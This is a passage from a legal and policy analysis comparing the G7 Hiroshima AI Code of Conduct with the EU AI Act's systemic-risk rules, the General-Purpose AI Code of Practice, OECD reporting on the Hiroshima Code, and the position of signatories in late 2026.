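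| Risk in Recital 110 | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical to nuclear weapons | Fixed risk | Fixed risk |
| Cyber offence | Fixed risk | Fixed risk |
| Control and alignment | Fixed risk, as "loss of control" | Fixed risk, as "loss of control" |
| Disinformation | Part of a fixed risk, persuasion and manipulation | Partly within a fixed risk, "harmful manipulation" |
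| Bias and discrimination | Fixed risk if large-scale and illegal | Example to consider; bias also a possible cause of risk |
| Privacy | Optional | Example to consider |
| Self-replication | Possible cause of risk | Possible cause of risk, including loss of control |
| Tool use | Possible cause of risk | Possible cause of risk |
| Critical infrastructure | Optional | Example to consider; also mentioned under cyber offence |
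| Chain reaction | One way in which a risk can unfold | Feature that can help to make a risk systemic |

The G7 list never included automated AI research, although its phrase "training other models" is close in meaning. The final text lists automated AI research as a possible cause of risk, and also includes models that create or improve other models under loss of control.

The oldest phrases survived best: Appendix 1.4 still refers to lowering "the barriers to entry" for weapons and to "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use" in cyberattacks, all from the American commitments of July 2023. Only some of the G7's own additions survived intact. The appendix keeps nuclear risks in full, but it replaces disinformation with the narrower idea of strategically distorting people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. It also drops the phrase "entire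 city" and refers only in general terms to chain reactions.

Discrimination lost the most prominence between the two versions. One likely reason is that the Act defines systemic risk to cover only risks "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Kutterer pointed out in January 2024 that many known risks don't fit this definition well. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 listed bias, disinformation and privacy among its risks, but developers had already found most of the listed risks in smaller models. The G7 had no such test, so it could list bias alongside nuclear weapons. In the final EU Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues make the link to advanced capabilities an essential characteristic of every systemic risk.

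Neither the taxonomy in the EU AI Office draft nor the final text's appendix on systemic risks names the Hiroshima Code. The draft gives standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting organisations as examples of "international approaches". Its opening statement also acknowledges an earlier EU code of practice, on disinformation. Appendix 1.4 of the final text is a little more helpful, because it refers to international approaches "pursuant to Article 56(1) and recital 110". That reference leads to the G7's wording, though the text there does not name the G7.

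### The legal weight of the shared wording

Article 55 contains the binding duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines those risks in general terms, such as negative effects on public health, safety or fundamental rights, and mentions neither chemical weapons nor self-replication. Recital 110 can fill in some of the detail, so the AI Office could cite it if a provider argued that self-replication had nothing to do with systemic risk. But to fine the provider, the Office would have to show a breach of a duty in the Act itself, and a risk outside the definition does not become systemic just because the recital mentions it.

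The copying shows that the Act's drafters knew the G7 list and found it useful for explaining a concept they already had, but not that the list led them to impose stricter duties. The compromise of 28 November had no risk list, yet it already required providers to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks".

The Hiroshima Code also gained no legal status in the EU from the use of its wording in recital 110. The recital does not name the Code or refer to future versions of it. The G7 may revise Action 1 at any time, but the recital would keep the 2023 wording until the EU amended the Act.

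## Whether following the G7 code helps a company comply with EU law

Recital 110 gives no benefit to companies that follow the Hiroshima Code, but in early 2024 some members of the European Parliament wanted a closer link. They told CSIS that they supported developing the G7 code until it met EU requirements. A provider that could show it followed the code would then have had a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's codes of practice for general-purpose AI models, which had not yet been written.

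The plan had practical advantages. CSIS calculated that the EU needed a draft by February 2025, then eleven months away, and the Hiroshima Code already existed. The other G7 members would have gained a say in rules that were likely to set a precedent, and companies could have used the same practices in several countries. CSIS also expected the link to the EU to spread the code's use.

The main obstacle was that the eleven actions were vague, as CSIS itself pointed out. A presumption only works if a regulator can tell whether a company has followed the text, and an instruction to "identify, evaluate and mitigate" risks leaves almost everything to interpretation. The G7 would have had to turn the actions into "monitorable and enforceable tasks", with substantial help from industry. CSIS thought this was worth doing even if the EU never used the result.

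Instead, the EU wrote its own text. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the work, which began in July 2024 and involved more than 1,400 participants, according to the European Commission. The G7 took up another of CSIS's recommendations and had the OECD build a monitoring tool. Organisations use it to report how they apply the eleven actions, but it doesn't make the actions any more specific. The presumption never became law. In the current text, reproduced in the EU AI Act's *Article 56 Codes of Practice*, only codes drawn up "at Union level" have a legal role.

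### The legal effect of the EU Code of Practice

Commentators disagree on whether the right to rely on the EU Code of Practice amounts to a presumption of conformity. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that it does, and that regulators "will assume that adherence to the Code demonstrates compliance". The law firm DLA Piper (2025) wrote that signatories get no such legal presumption. When the first draft appeared, Laura Caroli wrote for CSIS that she expected "similar effects to a presumption of conformity", but noted that only harmonised standards can legally provide one. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request.

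DLA Piper and Caroli are right about the law. Recital 117 of the EU AI Act lets providers "rely on" codes of practice but ties the presumption of compliance to harmonised standards. In their chapter of the EU Code of Practice, Samwald and colleagues also warn that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. That warning doesn't by itself rule out a presumption of compliance, because a presumption isn't conclusive either.

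Caroli's comparison also relied on the Commission's power, under the original Article 56, to approve a code of practice and give it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in July 2026, removed that power from the article.

CSET describes the Commission's behaviour more accurately. On 1 August 2025 the Commission published an opinion that the EU Code of Practice meets the requirements of Articles 53 and 55, as CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports. For providers that adhere to that code, the Commission mainly checks whether they keep their commitments. Other providers must report what they do instead and explain why it is enough, "for instance by carrying out a gap analysis" against the EU Code of Practice, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. They may also receive more requests for information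 and for access to their models.

A company that follows only the Hiroshima Code belongs to this second group. It can submit its G7-inspired policies and test results as evidence, but the Commission will expect it to explain how they satisfy the Act. The EU Code of Practice is the obvious benchmark for that explanation.

### An example: a model above the threshold

Suppose a developer follows all eleven Hiroshima actions but has not signed the EU Code of Practice. It has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations and wants to offer it in the EU. It must first notify the Commission that it has such a model, a duty with no parallel in the G7 code. The table compares the other main duties.

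| Area | Hiroshima Code | AI Act | Added detail in the EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk policy | Adopt and disclose a policy | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | A written framework, confirmed at least two weeks before release and reassessed at least every 12 months |
| Testing | Internal and independent external tests | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing | Full risk assessment before release, with a report to the AI Office |
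| Decision to release | No written criteria | No written criteria | Written criteria for acceptable risk |
| Incidents | Share information and report incidents | Report serious incidents without undue delay | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Security | Physical security, cybersecurity, protection against insiders | Adequate protection of the model and its infrastructure | A written goal naming the types of attacker to defend against |
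| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities, limits and uses | Documentation for authorities and for companies building on the model; public summary of training content | A standard documentation form |
| Copyright | Safeguards "encouraged" | A policy to comply with EU copyright law | Practical measures, including lawful sourcing of training data |

The deadlines in the last column are commitments by signatories, so they do not bind the developer in the example.

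The two codes differ most on the decision to release a model. Under the EU Code of Practice, a company must define measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. It must explain why the risk is acceptable at each tier and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If the risk is not acceptable, the company must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model until it has reduced the risk. Companies still choose their own limits, as CSET points out, but they must do so in advance, so they cannot easily loosen them just before a launch. The Hiroshima Code does not require a developer to write down what would make it stop.

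The AI Office also receives much more than a published policy. Signatories give the Office unredacted access to their framework within five business days of confirming it. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier its models have reached so far. For each model, the Office receives a report with the results of all relevant evaluations and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation. Companies normally update this report every six months for their most capable models.

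For incidents, the time limit depends on the harm and starts when the company learns that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law

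While the incident remains unresolved, the company sends an update at least every four weeks, and a final report is due within 60 days of its resolution. Under the Hiroshima Code, the company could wait months to tell other developers about an incident and still claim to have shared information responsibly.

Public transparency is an exception to this pattern, because the G7 asks for more in some respects. It asks for public reports on every significant new release, while most of the EU documentation goes to the AI Office or to business customers. Signatories of the EU Code of Practice publish summaries of their safety documents only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. CSET criticised this because it limits outside scrutiny. However, the Act requires a public summary of training content, which the Hiroshima Code does not.

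How much work a developer has saved therefore depends on what it did under the G7 code. If it has run serious tests, secured its model weights and kept good incident records, it already has much of the evidence it needs and mainly lacks the notification, the EU-specific documents and the copyright policy. A developer with only a short policy and a few tests could also say that it follows the G7 code, but it would have to redo nearly everything. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

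### G7 actions outside the model rules

Following some parts of the G7 code does not help a company comply with the EU's rules on general-purpose models. Under action 9, developers should work on climate change, global health and education, and under action 8 they should give priority to research on societal risks. Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act do not require either. The EU Code of Practice encourages companies to advance safety research and share evaluation methods, but only in its introductory principles.

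Action 10, on technical standards, could help indirectly. Samwald and colleagues write that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same topics. A company that has already adopted such a standard could reuse that work, though the benefit would come from the standard rather than the G7 code.

Under Action 7 of the G7 code, companies should use watermarks or similar techniques where feasible. Article 50 of the AI Act legally requires AI-generated content to be marked in machine-readable form. This duty applies to providers of AI systems, such as image generators, and not to model providers as such. It has applied since 2 August 2026, although the Omnibus gave more time to systems that were already on the market, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. More than 180 organisations had signed a separate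 EU code on labelling content by the time the duty began to apply, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

Under Action 11, developers should take measures on data quality and harmful bias. The Act has detailed rules on both for high-risk uses such as recruitment, but the Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Hiroshima Code again covers these uses before the EU rules apply, but only for developers that choose to follow it.

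### Who checks

The OECD launched its reporting framework for the Hiroshima Code on 7 February 2025, after a pilot in 2024. Organisations answer 39 questions in seven sections, and the OECD publishes their answers. It released the first 19 reports in spring 2025. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers from the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, counts 24 reports by late November 2025. The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* gives a total of 25 for the first round.

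Nine of the 24 organisations were Japanese, including Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank, and seven were American, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The other eight included the Canadian telecoms company TELUS, the Israeli developer AI21 and a South Korean preparatory school. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, the reports range from 9 pages, by a German consultancy, to 60, by Microsoft.

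The reviewers found the exercise useful because filling in the questionnaire helped some companies find gaps in their own procedures. But they found most answers "high-level and difficult to verify". Companies often did not separate what they already did from what they planned to do. They described adversarial tests but rarely gave numbers showing how well their safeguards worked. This was partly because many questions only required an organisation to say whether it did something. Brookings receives donations from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and one of the reviewers has since joined Amazon, so bias against the industry probably does not explain the critical findings.

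The Act's duties apply to individual models, but 13 of the 24 organisations reported only on company-wide practices. Ten covered both company-wide practices and particular models, and one focused mainly on models. A typical report could therefore help explain how a company is organised, but it would not show that a given model is safe enough to release.

The OECD launched version 2.0 of the questionnaire on 28 May 2026. It has separate questions for model developers, application developers and companies that use AI, and is meant to be easier for small firms. According to the OECD (2026), more than 50 organisations had promised to complete it, including Amazon, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The next review will draw on reports received by 1 September. The new format may make answers easier to compare, but reporting is still voluntary.

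Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model for evaluation, order a provider to reduce risks, have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled, and impose the fines in the Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that its evaluations can extend to source code. The Office also has one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies to report the provider of a model they build on. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the Office and can warn it about systemic risks.

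In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which began before August 2026, as its preferred tool. It may use its new formal powers where dialogue is not sufficient. A developer that follows the Hiroshima Code could find its records useful in such a dialogue, but the powers are only a few months old, and it is too early to know how much credit the AI Office will give for practices outside the EU Code of Practice.

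### The position in late 2026

About 26 companies were among the first to sign the EU Code of Practice when it opened for signature, Euronews reported on 1 August 2025. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, down from 28 that April. Eight small organisations had disappeared from the list and one had joined. The Commission gave no reason, but signatories may withdraw at any time. The largest signatories all remained: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

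Meta refused to sign the EU Code of Practice. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, cited "legal uncertainties" and measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*. The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations to the Act. Both can be partly right, since the code is voluntary but far more detailed than the law, and companies that refuse it may still have to compare their own measures with it. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticized the rest as "overreach", as TechInformed reported, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. No Chinese companies were among the first signatories, and large developers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed as of September 2026.

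Only five companies appear both on the September list and among the 24 OECD reporters: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. If Cohere and Mistral AI keep their promise to report, there will be seven. None of the nine Japanese reporters has signed the EU Code of Practice, though some may not offer a general-purpose model in the EU and so have no reason to. The G7 process has thus attracted many organisations that the EU's model rules may never affect, but not Meta and xAI, the best-known companies that rejected all or part of the EU Code of Practice.

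The Digital Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its main change for companies with general-purpose models concerns supervision. The AI Office alone now supervises an AI system when the same company or group makes both the system and the model it is built on, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. A company whose chatbot runs on its own model therefore deals with one regulator for both, with some exceptions. The Omnibus did not change the AI Office's duty to consider international approaches.

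CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance* describes how a country could build the Hiroshima Code into its rules by referring to it, using consistent content, or formally incorporating it. The EU has used some consistent content, most visibly in the risk list of Recital 110. Neither the Commission's FAQ nor the July 2026 update of its Q&A on the EU Code of Practice mentions the Hiroshima Code or the OECD reports as a way to show compliance. The OECD presents version 2.0 as consistent with the Hiroshima Code and other common approaches to risk management, but this does not confirm that a report satisfies any EU duty.

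An official table matching the G7 actions to the measures in the EU Code of Practice could save companies some paperwork without a change in the law. A provider would still have to produce the missing risk criteria and test results for each model.
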